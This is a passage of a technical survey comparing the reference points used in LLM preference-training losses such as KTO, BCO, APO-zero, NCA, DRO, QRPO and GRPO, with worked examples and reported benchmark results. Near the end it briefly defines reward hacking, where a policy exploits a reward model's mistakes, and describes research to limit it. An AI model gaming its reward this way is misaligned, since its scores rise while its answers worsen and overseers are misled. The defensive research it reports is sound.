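That is true of the loss, but KTO does not backpropagate through $z_0$, which, according to the paper, "exists purely to control the loss saturation".

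In the microbatch from the previous section, cold water had a reward of 12 nats, "Sydney" had −6, and $z_0$ was 4. Suppose a crude change then adds 10 nats to every log-ratio:

| Gradient weight after the rise | $z_0$ estimated (14) | $z_0$ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water (desirable, reward 22) | 0.0214 | 0.0090 |
| Sydney (undesirable, reward 4) | 0.0197 | 0.0240 |

When $z_0$ is estimated, neither weight changes, so nothing in the update moves the policy back. When $z_0$ is fixed at 0, the downward push on "Sydney" is 2.7 times the upward push on cold water, and training tends to undo the rise. In this example, the fixed reference point counteracts a crude change more than the estimated one does, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the paper's argument.

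This resistance depends on having both labels in the data. If nearly all the answers are desirable and the reference point is fixed at zero, a crude rise in rewards lowers the loss, and training then slows as the answers reach the flat part of the curve. An estimated $z_0$ rises with the rewards and keeps the answers on the steep part, so training continues.

### Removing parts of KTO

Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, give some idea of how much this matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran theirs on Zephyr-SFT, a model built on Mistral-7B, training each variant for one pass through UltraFeedback. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which contains difficult reasoning tasks.

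| Variant | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-SFT before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| $z_0$ fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave value function, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Risk-neutral (straight-line) value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Fixing $z_0$ at 0 lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. The GSM8K score was still 10.5 points above the starting model's, so most of KTO's gain there did not depend on the estimate. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a programming test, changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

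The risk-neutral variant replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line. The reference point affects training only through the curve's bend, and a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the reference point drops out of the gradient and no answer saturates. Training keeps lowering the probability of undesirable answers at full strength, however improbable they already are, which may explain why the BBH score fell to 6.1.

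The variant without a reference model saves memory by assigning every answer the same reference probability. An answer then counts as a gain if it is more probable than the policy's own answers on average. This variant needed a $\lambda_D$ of 1.75 to reach the scores shown, and it lost several points on both benchmarks at 1.5 or 2.0.

The paper gives no error bars for these scores, and the noise appears to be large. Every GSM8K score in these results is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be if the researchers had used 200 of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. With 200 questions, a drop of 4 points is eight questions, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33, which is within the paper's recommended range, lowered BBH by 7.2 points, twice as much as removing $z_0$ did. The drop from fixing $z_0$ at 0 could therefore well be noise, though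 the collapse of the risk-neutral variant is far too large to be.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) challenges KTO's reference point more directly with a rival method, BCO, which starts from DPO instead of psychology. BCO treats the policy as a yes-or-no classifier whose score for an answer is the implicit reward, including the factor β. Its loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the ordinary classifier loss from the first section, with a reference point $\delta$ that may be negative.

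Their main theorem relates this loss to DPO's. Take a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Let $a = \hat r_w - \delta$ be the height of the preferred answer's reward above the reference point, and $b = \delta - \hat r_l$ the depth of the rejected answer's reward below it. Whatever $\delta$ is, $a + b$ equals the gap between the two rewards. Since $-\log\sigma(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$, the classifier loss for the two answers together is

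$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big] = \log\big[1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\big]$$

The DPO loss for the same pair is $\log[1 + e^{-(a+b)}]$. The classifier loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always larger than the DPO loss. A policy that reaches a given classifier loss therefore has a DPO loss below that value.

The best place for $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards, where the sum of the two extra terms is smallest. Their product, $e^{-(a+b)}$, does not depend on $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The two terms are equal when $a = b$, which happens when $\delta$ is at the midpoint.

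Suppose the scaled rewards are −0.2 for the preferred answer and −1.8 for the rejected one:

| | Loss on preferred answer | Loss on rejected answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 0.184 |
| BCE, reference point 0 | 0.798 | 0.153 | 0.951 |
| BCE, reference point −1 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.742 |

Moving the reference point to the midpoint tightens the bound from 0.951 to 0.742, which is still four times the DPO loss. The ratio grows as successful training widens the gap between the rewards. At a gap of 8, the DPO loss is 0.0003 and the tightest bound is 0.036, more than a hundred times as large. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the loss it bounds.

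A better reason to use the midpoint is its effect on the gradients. DPO always pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down with equal weight, which is 0.017 in this example if β is 0.1. BCE with the reference point at 0 gives the preferred answer a weight of 0.055 and the rejected one 0.014. Moving the reference point to −1 makes both weights 0.031, so they are equal, as in DPO, but nearly twice as large.

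Unpaired feedback has no pairs whose midpoint BCO could use, so BCO sets $\delta$ halfway between the average reward of all good answers and the average reward of all bad answers. To keep $\delta$ steady, it uses a running average over batches that gives recent ones the most weight. (A 2024 draft also reweighted prompts.) A single $\delta$ can't be the best choice for every prompt. For example, if we add a second prompt with rewards of −2.2 and −3.8, $\delta$ becomes −2. This shift lowers the second pair's loss from 2.33 to 0.95, but the first pair's loss is 0.95 with or without it.

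Unequal numbers of good and bad answers can cause a further error. BCO's formula gives each label half the weight, however many examples it has, but code that averages all the rewards in a batch gives more weight to the more common label. With ten answers at −1.8 for every one at −0.2, the pooled average is −1.65 instead of −1. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute this error to standard BCO and correct it by keeping a separate running average for each label. They trained models to imitate one user's writing, using other users' texts as the bad examples. Without the correction, their method lost accuracy as the two groups became unequal in size. With 1.5 bad examples for each good one and little text from the user, it did worse than plain SFT.

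Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, instead interpret the shift as a stand-in for $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in DPO. In the two-answer example from the first section, the implicit rewards were 0.38 and −0.62, and adding log Z would restore the true rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the midpoint, −0.12, gives 0.5 and −0.5. This centres the rewards on zero, which is all a classifier needs to separate one good answer from one bad one, but it does not recover their true level.

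### Why average rewards tend to fall below zero

KTO could never use the reference point of −1 in the example above, because it clamps its estimate at zero. This matters only if rewards really do average below zero during training, and their sign depends on whose answers go into the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0$$

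$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) \le 0$$

In the two-answer example where the policy had moved to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios of 0.59 and −1.61 average +0.37 over the policy's answers but −0.51 over the reference model's. This is because the policy mostly generates answers it has made more probable, while the reference model still generates many that the policy has made less probable.

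*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the second equation to explain why preferred answers often become less probable during DPO training. Every reward starts at zero, but once the policy differs from the reference model, the average reward over the reference model's answers has to be negative. Developers commonly create the reference model by running SFT on the preferred answers, so its typical answers resemble the preferred ones, and the average reward of the preferred answers should fall too.

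Rafailov and colleagues checked this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When SFT came before DPO, the rewards of preferred and rejected answers both fell while the gap between them widened. Without SFT, the average reward showed no clear trend and the rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. Rewards can therefore fall during successful training, but the probability that answers in the dataset lose has to go to answers outside it, and the researchers thought this could lead to overfitting.

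KTO estimates $z_0$ using borrowed answers from the dataset, not from either model, so neither equation determines the sign of the estimate. If training lowers the log-ratios of dataset answers in general, as it can after SFT on the same data, the estimate is negative and the clamp sets it to zero.

Jung and colleagues argue that preventing the reference point from going below zero obstructs learning. KTO pushes good answers above the reference point and bad answers below it, so the average reward stays near the reference point. The average therefore can't fall much below zero either, and the policy remains close to the reference model.

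In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, the scaled rewards of −0.2 and −1.8 correspond to −2 and −18 nats. If KTO could set $z_0$ to −10, it would give both answers a weight of 0.0214. With $z_0$ clamped at 0, the good answer has a weight of 0.0248 and the bad one 0.0122. The upward push on the good answer is then about twice the downward push on the bad one, which works against any further fall in the average reward.

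This conclusion doesn't quite follow from the equations. The second equation concerns the reference model's answers, whereas the loss uses the dataset's. Jung and colleagues treat the average over the dataset's preferred and rejected answers as approximately equal to the average over the reference model's answers. That is reasonable for the preferred answers, which SFT has trained the reference model to imitate, but less so for rejected answers, which the reference model might rarely produce. How far the average must fall in practice has to be measured.

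### What the BCO experiments found

Jung and colleagues trained four models with three to eight billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers in each dataset, then compared DPO, KTO, BCO and plain BCE, which sets the reference point to zero. Plain BCE and BCO use the same loss curve and differ only in the reference point, so comparing them tests its effect more cleanly than comparing KTO and BCO, which differ in both.

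When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, KTO's reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. BCO and DPO ended at similar, relatively high KL divergences from the reference model, while KTO and plain BCE levelled off at much lower ones. This evidence for the argument is less independent than it seems, because the researchers estimated the divergence from log-ratios using the second equation above, which makes their curves in effect the average reward with the sign reversed. The curves confirm that rewards stayed near zero when the reference point was zero, but they do not separately measure how much the models' behaviour changed.

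They measured quality by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set, and repeated every run with three random seeds. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, plain BCE always beat SFT but scored below DPO. Adding the midpoint shift clearly improved the results, and BCO matched DPO in most cases. BCO's leads over DPO on the two larger models with UltraFeedback were not statistically significant. KTO also beat SFT but generally scored below DPO.

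The models whose reference point was at or near zero also wrote shorter answers. The average lengths in tokens were:

| Model and dataset | Plain BCE | KTO | DPO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 283 | 298 | 326 | 333 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | 324 | 323 | 387 | 417 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | 310 | 317 | 325 | 337 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara | 331 | 345 | 375 | 398 |

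Model judges tend to favour long answers. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore length, but some of BCO's advantage over plain BCE and KTO may still come from length.

The third dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers. Jung and colleagues counted the top helpfulness rating, 4, as a thumbs-up and all lower ratings as a thumbs-down, which gave 14,442 labelled answers. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

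They also used HelpSteer2 to train two models that already followed instructions, and tested them on three chat benchmarks that use models as judges. The AlpacaEval scores below are corrected for answer length, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

| | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| with KTO | 8.24 ± 0.10 | 23.4 ± 0.8 | 27.8 |
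| with DPO | 8.17 ± 0.10 | 26.0 ± 0.5 | 29.5 |
| with BCO | 8.32 ± 0.10 | 28.6 ± 0.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with KTO | 8.30 ± 0.07 | 28.3 ± 0.7 | 47.8 |
| with DPO | 8.40 ± 0.10 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 8.59 ± 0.04 | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 50.6 |

BCO scored higher than KTO in all six comparisons. The five-point gap on AlpacaEval with Llama is the most convincing, because it is many times the standard deviation and the score adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, the intervals for KTO and BCO, roughly two points either way, overlap on both models. All three methods slightly lowered Qwen's score on AlpacaEval.

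### How much of this is the clamp's fault?

Ethayarajh and colleagues wrote that if SFT has already used the same desirable answers as KTO, the estimate $z_0$ "will quickly approach zero", and a developer can then set it to 0 and skip the extra pass through the models. They explain that the policy has already learned what is desirable, so preference training mainly takes probability away from undesirable answers and spreads it thinly, which keeps the divergence small. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no SFT, or when SFT used other data.

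The BCO experiments on UltraFeedback and Capybara fit the case where the KTO paper predicts an estimate of zero. The Zephyr ablation does not, because Zephyr-SFT was trained on a different dataset, UltraChat. This could explain the drop in performance when $z_0$ was fixed at 0, if that drop was real.

A zero can still be harmful when it is expected, because a clamped estimate is zero both when the policy has hardly moved and when the log-ratios have fallen well below zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed KTO, had the first case in mind, while Jung and colleagues, who proposed BCO, had the second. Jung and colleagues plotted the reference point after clamping, so their plot can't distinguish the two cases. A developer could tell which case applies to a given run by logging the average before the clamp.

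The learning rate is a more serious problem for the comparison with KTO. Jung and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every method in most runs, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the HelpSteer2 win rates. The recommended starting point for KTO is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 10 times the first rate and 25 times the second. Too low a rate would also keep a policy close to its reference model, so it could produce the same symptoms as a badly placed reference point. However, in the main experiments of the original KTO paper, KTO matched DPO even at the lower DPO rate.

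The low learning rate is a weaker objection to the comparison between plain BCE and BCO. The two losses have the same curve, start with the same gradient and were run at the same rate, yet the model trained with BCO won more often and moved further from the reference model. The midpoint must have caused that difference, though plain BCE might have matched BCO at a higher rate or with more training.

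The loss weights may also have put KTO at a disadvantage on HelpSteer2. Only 39% of the labelled answers were thumbs-up, so with $\lambda_U$ at 1, KTO's rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between about 1.6 and 2.4. The BCO paper reports raising $\lambda_U$ to 1.58, which adds weight to the label that was already more common. The desirable answers would then have had only 0.4 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, while the KTO paper recommends 1 to 1.5 times. In the Zephyr ablations, a ratio of 0.5 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. The reported $\lambda_U$ may be a misprint for $\lambda_D$, but if the researchers did set $\lambda_U$ to 1.58, KTO's HelpSteer2 results are weak evidence about the clamp.

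Lin and Han later compared plain BCE with BCO and found a much smaller difference. They collected Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions to math problems, had a stronger model correct them with as few edits as possible, and trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 pairs of corrected and wrong solutions.

| | Mathematics (six tests) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.8 | 83.0 | 47.1 |
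| Plain BCE, reference point 0 | 51.5 | 85.8 | 52.8 |
| BCO, moving midpoint | 52.1 | 84.8 | 53.3 |

Lin and Han attribute the midpoint's effect to rewards that rise during training, whereas Jung and colleagues were concerned about falling rewards. With the reference point at zero, the corrected solutions soon reach the flat part of the curve and stop affecting the policy. BCO's midpoint rises with the rewards, so training continues and the policy moves further from the reference model, which means it may lose more of its earlier ability. On this account, staying close to the reference model limits training but helps preserve that ability, which fits BCO's lower IFEval score. However, the differences are small and inconsistent across tests. Plain BCE scored 5.3 points higher on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, while BCO scored 4.5 points higher on another competition, AMC 2023.

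### Why the log-sigmoid curve failed in one paper and worked in another

The evidence on $\log\sigma$ still conflicts. In the Zephyr ablations, replacing KTO's curve with $\log\sigma$ lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but BCO uses $\log\sigma$ and usually beats KTO.

This may be partly because the ablation changed the curve but kept KTO's reference point. The log-sigmoid curve gives nearly full weight to answers on the wrong side of the reference point, so a badly placed reference point does more damage. With rewards of −2 and −18 nats and the reference point at zero, KTO's curve pushes the good answer up twice as hard as it pushes the bad answer down, while for the log-sigmoid curve the ratio is almost four. Moving the reference point to the midpoint between the two rewards makes the pushes equal under both curves.

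This can't be the whole explanation, because plain BCE also uses the log-sigmoid curve with a reference point of zero, and it did about as well as KTO in the BCO experiments. Those experiments measured a judge's preference between chat answers, while the Zephyr ablations measured correct answers to mathematics and reasoning problems. But the log-sigmoid curve can still work for mathematics, since both of Lin and Han's versions raised Qwen3-8B's average by about five points.

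Label quality may explain some of the rest. Lin and Han checked each final answer against the known solution, so answers labelled wrong nearly always were. UltraFeedback's labels are judgements of which answer is better, and the KTO experiments split each pair into a good and a bad answer even when both were good or both were poor. The log-sigmoid curve keeps fitting such mistakes at full strength, while their influence fades under KTO's curve. But KTO did not come out ahead when Ma and colleagues used noisy labels. Their bad examples were other people's writing, much of which the target user could have written too, and BCO still beat KTO on all ten measures of overlap with the user's real text, by 0.002 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods mostly did worse than SFT on the user's own writing.

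Separating the effects would take an experiment that trains both curves with both reference points. The least explored combination is KTO's curve with a reference point that can go negative. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used it for a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. Estimating log-probabilities for such models takes a lot of computation, so they replaced KTO's mismatched pairs with the average reward of the batch, without a clamp. They argue that this centres the rewards on the steep part of the curve and makes the gradients less noisy. The model trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 62.3% against the original, as scored by a model judge with ties taken into account. This shows that KTO's curve can work without the clamp, but not whether the clamp would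 have made the result worse, because the comparison was with the original model.

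## What else can serve as the reference point?

KTO estimates its reference point from answers paired with the wrong prompts, and BCO puts it midway between the average rewards of good and bad answers. Other methods subtract a fixed number, a learned prediction or the reward of another answer. Some subtract it from the implicit reward, as KTO does, and others from a separate reward model's score.

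Suppose a reward model scores five answers to the same prompt at 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, an average of 1.8. A reference answer, written by the language model before preference training, scores 2.5.

| Reward | Minus zero | Minus the group mean (1.8) | Minus the reference answer's reward (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| 3 | +3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
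| −1 | −1 | −2.8 | −3.5 |

Four answers are gains relative to zero, three relative to the group mean and two relative to the reference answer. If all the scores for this prompt were 3 points higher, including the reference answer's, every answer would be a gain relative to zero, but the last two columns would stay the same. Reward models trained on comparisons can have any such offset, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A reward-model score of zero therefore means little, but an implicit reward of zero means that the policy gives the answer the same probability as the reference model does.

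Methods differ in what they average to get the reference point, whether they use the same one for all prompts, whether they estimate or learn it, and whether they let gradients flow through it.

### A fixed zero

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, started from the problem that a preference pair shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. If a model's own answers deserve 9 out of 10 and a dataset's preferred answers deserve 8, making the preferred answers more probable may make the model worse. About 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues wanted to train.

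Their loss for data that is better than the model is APO-zero. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, including the factor β, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

The loss pushes the preferred answer's probability above its starting level and the rejected answer's below it.

On a pair, this is KTO with $z_0$ = 0 and both weights equal to 1. KTO's loss is then $1 - \sigma(\hat r_w)$ for the preferred answer and $1 - \sigma(-\hat r_l)$ for the rejected one. Because $1 - \sigma(-t) = \sigma(t)$, the two add up to

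$$1 - \sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l) = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}$$

The constant has zero gradient, so both losses train the policy the same way. For the wine-stain rewards of 0.3 and −0.1, the KTO losses add up to 0.90 and the APO-zero loss is −0.10.

For data that is worse than the model, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed APO-down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

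The first term lowers the preferred answer's reward, and the second increases its margin over the rejected answer's reward. Both answers should become less probable, and the rejected answer's probability should fall more.

To test these losses, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each and tested 18 checkpoints per run on MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. They also ran a paired version of KTO, which has the same curve as APO-zero but uses the KL divergence as its reference point. These are the average changes in score over the checkpoints, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test:

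| Source of the pairs | APO-zero | Paired KTO | APO-down | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, mostly weaker | −2.0 / +1.3 | −2.9 / +1.2 | +0.6 / +3.5 | −0.7 / +2.9 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0 / +2.2 | −0.5 / +1.1 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +0.6 / +2.7 |
| The model's own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of them | +2.9 / +4.4 | +0.8 / +2.9 | −5.2 / −3.6 | −1.7 / +2.8 |

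The direction of training mattered a great deal. APO-down did best on the weak answers and worst on the revised ones, as expected from its design. The choice between zero and the KL divergence mattered less. Zero was ahead in all six comparisons, but by no more than about two points, and scores typically varied by one or two points between checkpoints. On the fourth dataset, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, the order depended on the test version. On the August version, the best APO-zero checkpoint lost 4.9 points while the best paired-KTO checkpoint gained 2.3. Given these results and the Zephyr ablation, which slightly favoured an estimated reference point, neither zero nor the KL divergence is clearly better.

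Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) arrives at zero by a different argument. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine an answer that came, with equal chance, from either the best policy $\pi^*$ or the reference model. The probability that it came from the best policy is

$$\frac{\pi^*}{\pi^* + \pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

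Both sources are equally likely when the log-ratio is zero. NCA trains the implicit reward to tell the two sources apart. For a pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The middle term works against the first. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which compares such losses for speech models, describes it as a counterweight to unrestricted growth of the preferred answer's score. The slope of the loss with respect to $\hat r_w$ is $-1 + 1.5\,\sigma(\hat r_w)$, which is zero when $\hat r_w$ is log 2, or about 0.69. NCA raises the preferred answer's reward when it is below this value and lowers it when it is above, whereas APO-zero keeps raising it with diminishing force.

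If β is 1, a reward of log 2 means the answer's probability has doubled. Doubling is the right amount if the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the best policy always gives the preferred one. If β is 0.1, the same reward requires a 1,024-fold increase, and the argument about guessing the source no longer holds exactly.

Chen and colleagues tested NCA on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. A Mixtral 8×7B model's average score over eight reasoning, programming and mathematics tests rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA and fell to 50.1 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 24.5 to 35.7 with NCA and to 25.5 with DPO. NCA made the preferred answers more probable, while DPO made them less probable. This may explain the difference, since the preferred answer to a reasoning problem is often the correct one.

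NCA had mixed results on chat. It scored 90.3 on AlpacaEval, against 90.6 for DPO and 91.9 for KTO, but scored higher than both on MT-Bench. It had more information in that comparison, since it used GPT-4's ratings of four answers per prompt. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA when good answers are rare and the model should stay close to them.

### A learned value for each prompt

DPO cancels the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ by comparing two answers. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to predict it instead. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), needs only one answer at a time and a numerical reward for it. With the network's prediction written $V(x)$, the loss is

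$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac12\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $V(x)$ is the reference point, and $r - V(x)$ is the target for the implicit reward. If an answer scores above $V(x)$, training makes it more probable until its implicit reward reaches that target, and then training on it stops.

In the two-answer example, the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. At the start, both implicit rewards are zero, so the best $V$ is the average reward, 0.5, and the targets are 0.5 and −0.5. The policy cannot meet both targets, because that would require probabilities of 0.82 and 0.30, which add up to more than 1. The loss reaches zero only when $V$ rises to log Z, or 0.62. The targets are then 0.38 and −0.62, which are the implicit rewards of the best policy.

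Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy and its matching $V$ are the only optimum if the data covers every answer the reference model could give. Real datasets cover far fewer. If each prompt had only one answer, the network could set $V(x)$ equal to that answer's reward, and the loss would be zero without any change in the policy. DRO therefore relies on several answers per prompt, or on a network that generalises across prompts instead of memorising them.

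The experiments comparing DRO with KTO trained T5 models, an older family from Google, on UltraFeedback and used PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison favours DRO in one respect, because DRO used the numerical ratings while KTO used only whether each rating was above the batch average. The best of the three β values tried for KTO was also the largest, 5.0, so a larger one might have done better.

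In an ablation of DRO's reference point, the smaller model beat its SFT version 72.1% of the time when all prompts in a batch shared one value, and 76.6% of the time when each prompt had its own. KTO also uses one value for a whole batch, so this suggests that sharing hurts its performance too. However, DRO's squared loss may be more sensitive to errors in the reference point than KTO's flattening curve.

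### An answer's rank among the reference model's answers

DRO has to learn $\beta\log Z(x)$ because sampling gives a very poor estimate of it. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, and a few rare, high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

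Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by replacing the reward with a rank. The rank $q(x,y)$ is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. Whatever the original rewards look like, the ranks of the reference model's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. This gives $Z$ an exact formula, which is the same for every prompt:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

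$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \left(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the reference point $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.77, so an answer must beat 77% of the reference model's answers to count as a gain. For the best possible answer, the target is 0.23/0.1, or 2.3 nats, which is a tenfold rise in probability. For the worst, it is −7.7 nats. Lowering β raises the bar:

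| β | Reference point | Share of the reference model's answers that count as gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% |

Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a preference dataset where the preferred answers had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β at 0.1, the reference point lies between these averages, and training made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. With β at 0.01 or below, the reference point lies above both averages, and training made both kinds of answer less probable. This is direct evidence that the reference point determines which way training moves an answer.

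A high reference point does not necessarily make the model worse. The researchers got their best chat results with β at 0.0003, a setting at which nearly every training answer loses probability. Poor answers lost more than good ones, and the freed probability went to even better answers outside the dataset. But the loss does not control where that probability goes, and the models trained this way improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers advise against such small values of β for models that must keep many skills.

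The QRPO researchers trained 225 models with each method they compared. Programs written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of the tests on LeetCode problems before training with either method, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. When trained on UltraFeedback, the same Llama model scored 49.8% on AlpacaEval with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO, but Mistral 7B scored 38.8% with both. The researchers left KTO out of the comparison, partly because it departs so far from the KL-penalised objective.

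Estimating a rank requires samples from the reference model, but often very few. For Magpie-Air, a dataset of answers from a stronger model, one reference answer per prompt was enough. With only one, the estimated rank is always 0 or 1, which is equivalent to labelling an answer good or bad by comparing it with the reference answer.

### The average of a group of fresh answers

APO-zero, NCA, DRO and QRPO can all train on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning methods sample new answers from the policy during training, so they can compare each answer with how well the policy currently performs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average. The five answers in the opening example would get +2.2, +1.2, +0.2, −0.8 and −2.8. The usual version then divides by the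 group's standard deviation, here 1.72, which gives +1.28, +0.70, +0.12, −0.47 and −1.63. GRPO makes the first three answers more probable and the last two less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

If all five answers have the same reward, every difference is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy. This happens, for example, when all the solutions to a mathematics problem are wrong.

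Subtracting a reference point has a different effect here than in DRO. Suppose 100 is added to every reward. When the policy itself generates the answers, the extra upward pushes cancel on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the policy samples each answer exactly as often as its probability implies. Subtracting the group mean therefore makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. DRO uses a fixed dataset of answers that the policy did not sample, so the extra pushes do not cancel, and the policy would shift probability towards the answers in the dataset, good or bad. Richemond and colleagues stress that removing $V(x)$ from DRO or replacing it with another function would bias what the policy learns.

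The methods also differ in how high they set the reference point. GRPO uses the current policy's average reward. QRPO uses $\beta\log Z(x)$, which Matrenok and colleagues show equals the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. In the two-answer example, the best policy has an average reward of 0.73 and a KL divergence of 0.11, which leaves 0.62. QRPO uses this value from the start, so few of the reference model's answers count as gains. DRO's learned value starts near the average reward of the dataset's answers and moves towards $\beta\log Z(x)$ only as the policy improves.

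### The gap to a reference answer, passed through a sigmoid

In reward hacking, a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, so its rewards rise while its answers get worse. Two groups of researchers tried to limit this by subtracting a reference answer's reward from the reward for the policy's answer, then applying a nonlinear function to the difference.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define an answer as good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's reward. They want a policy that favours answers in proportion to their chance of being good. The KL-penalised objective multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so the reward to use is the logarithm of that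 chance:

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

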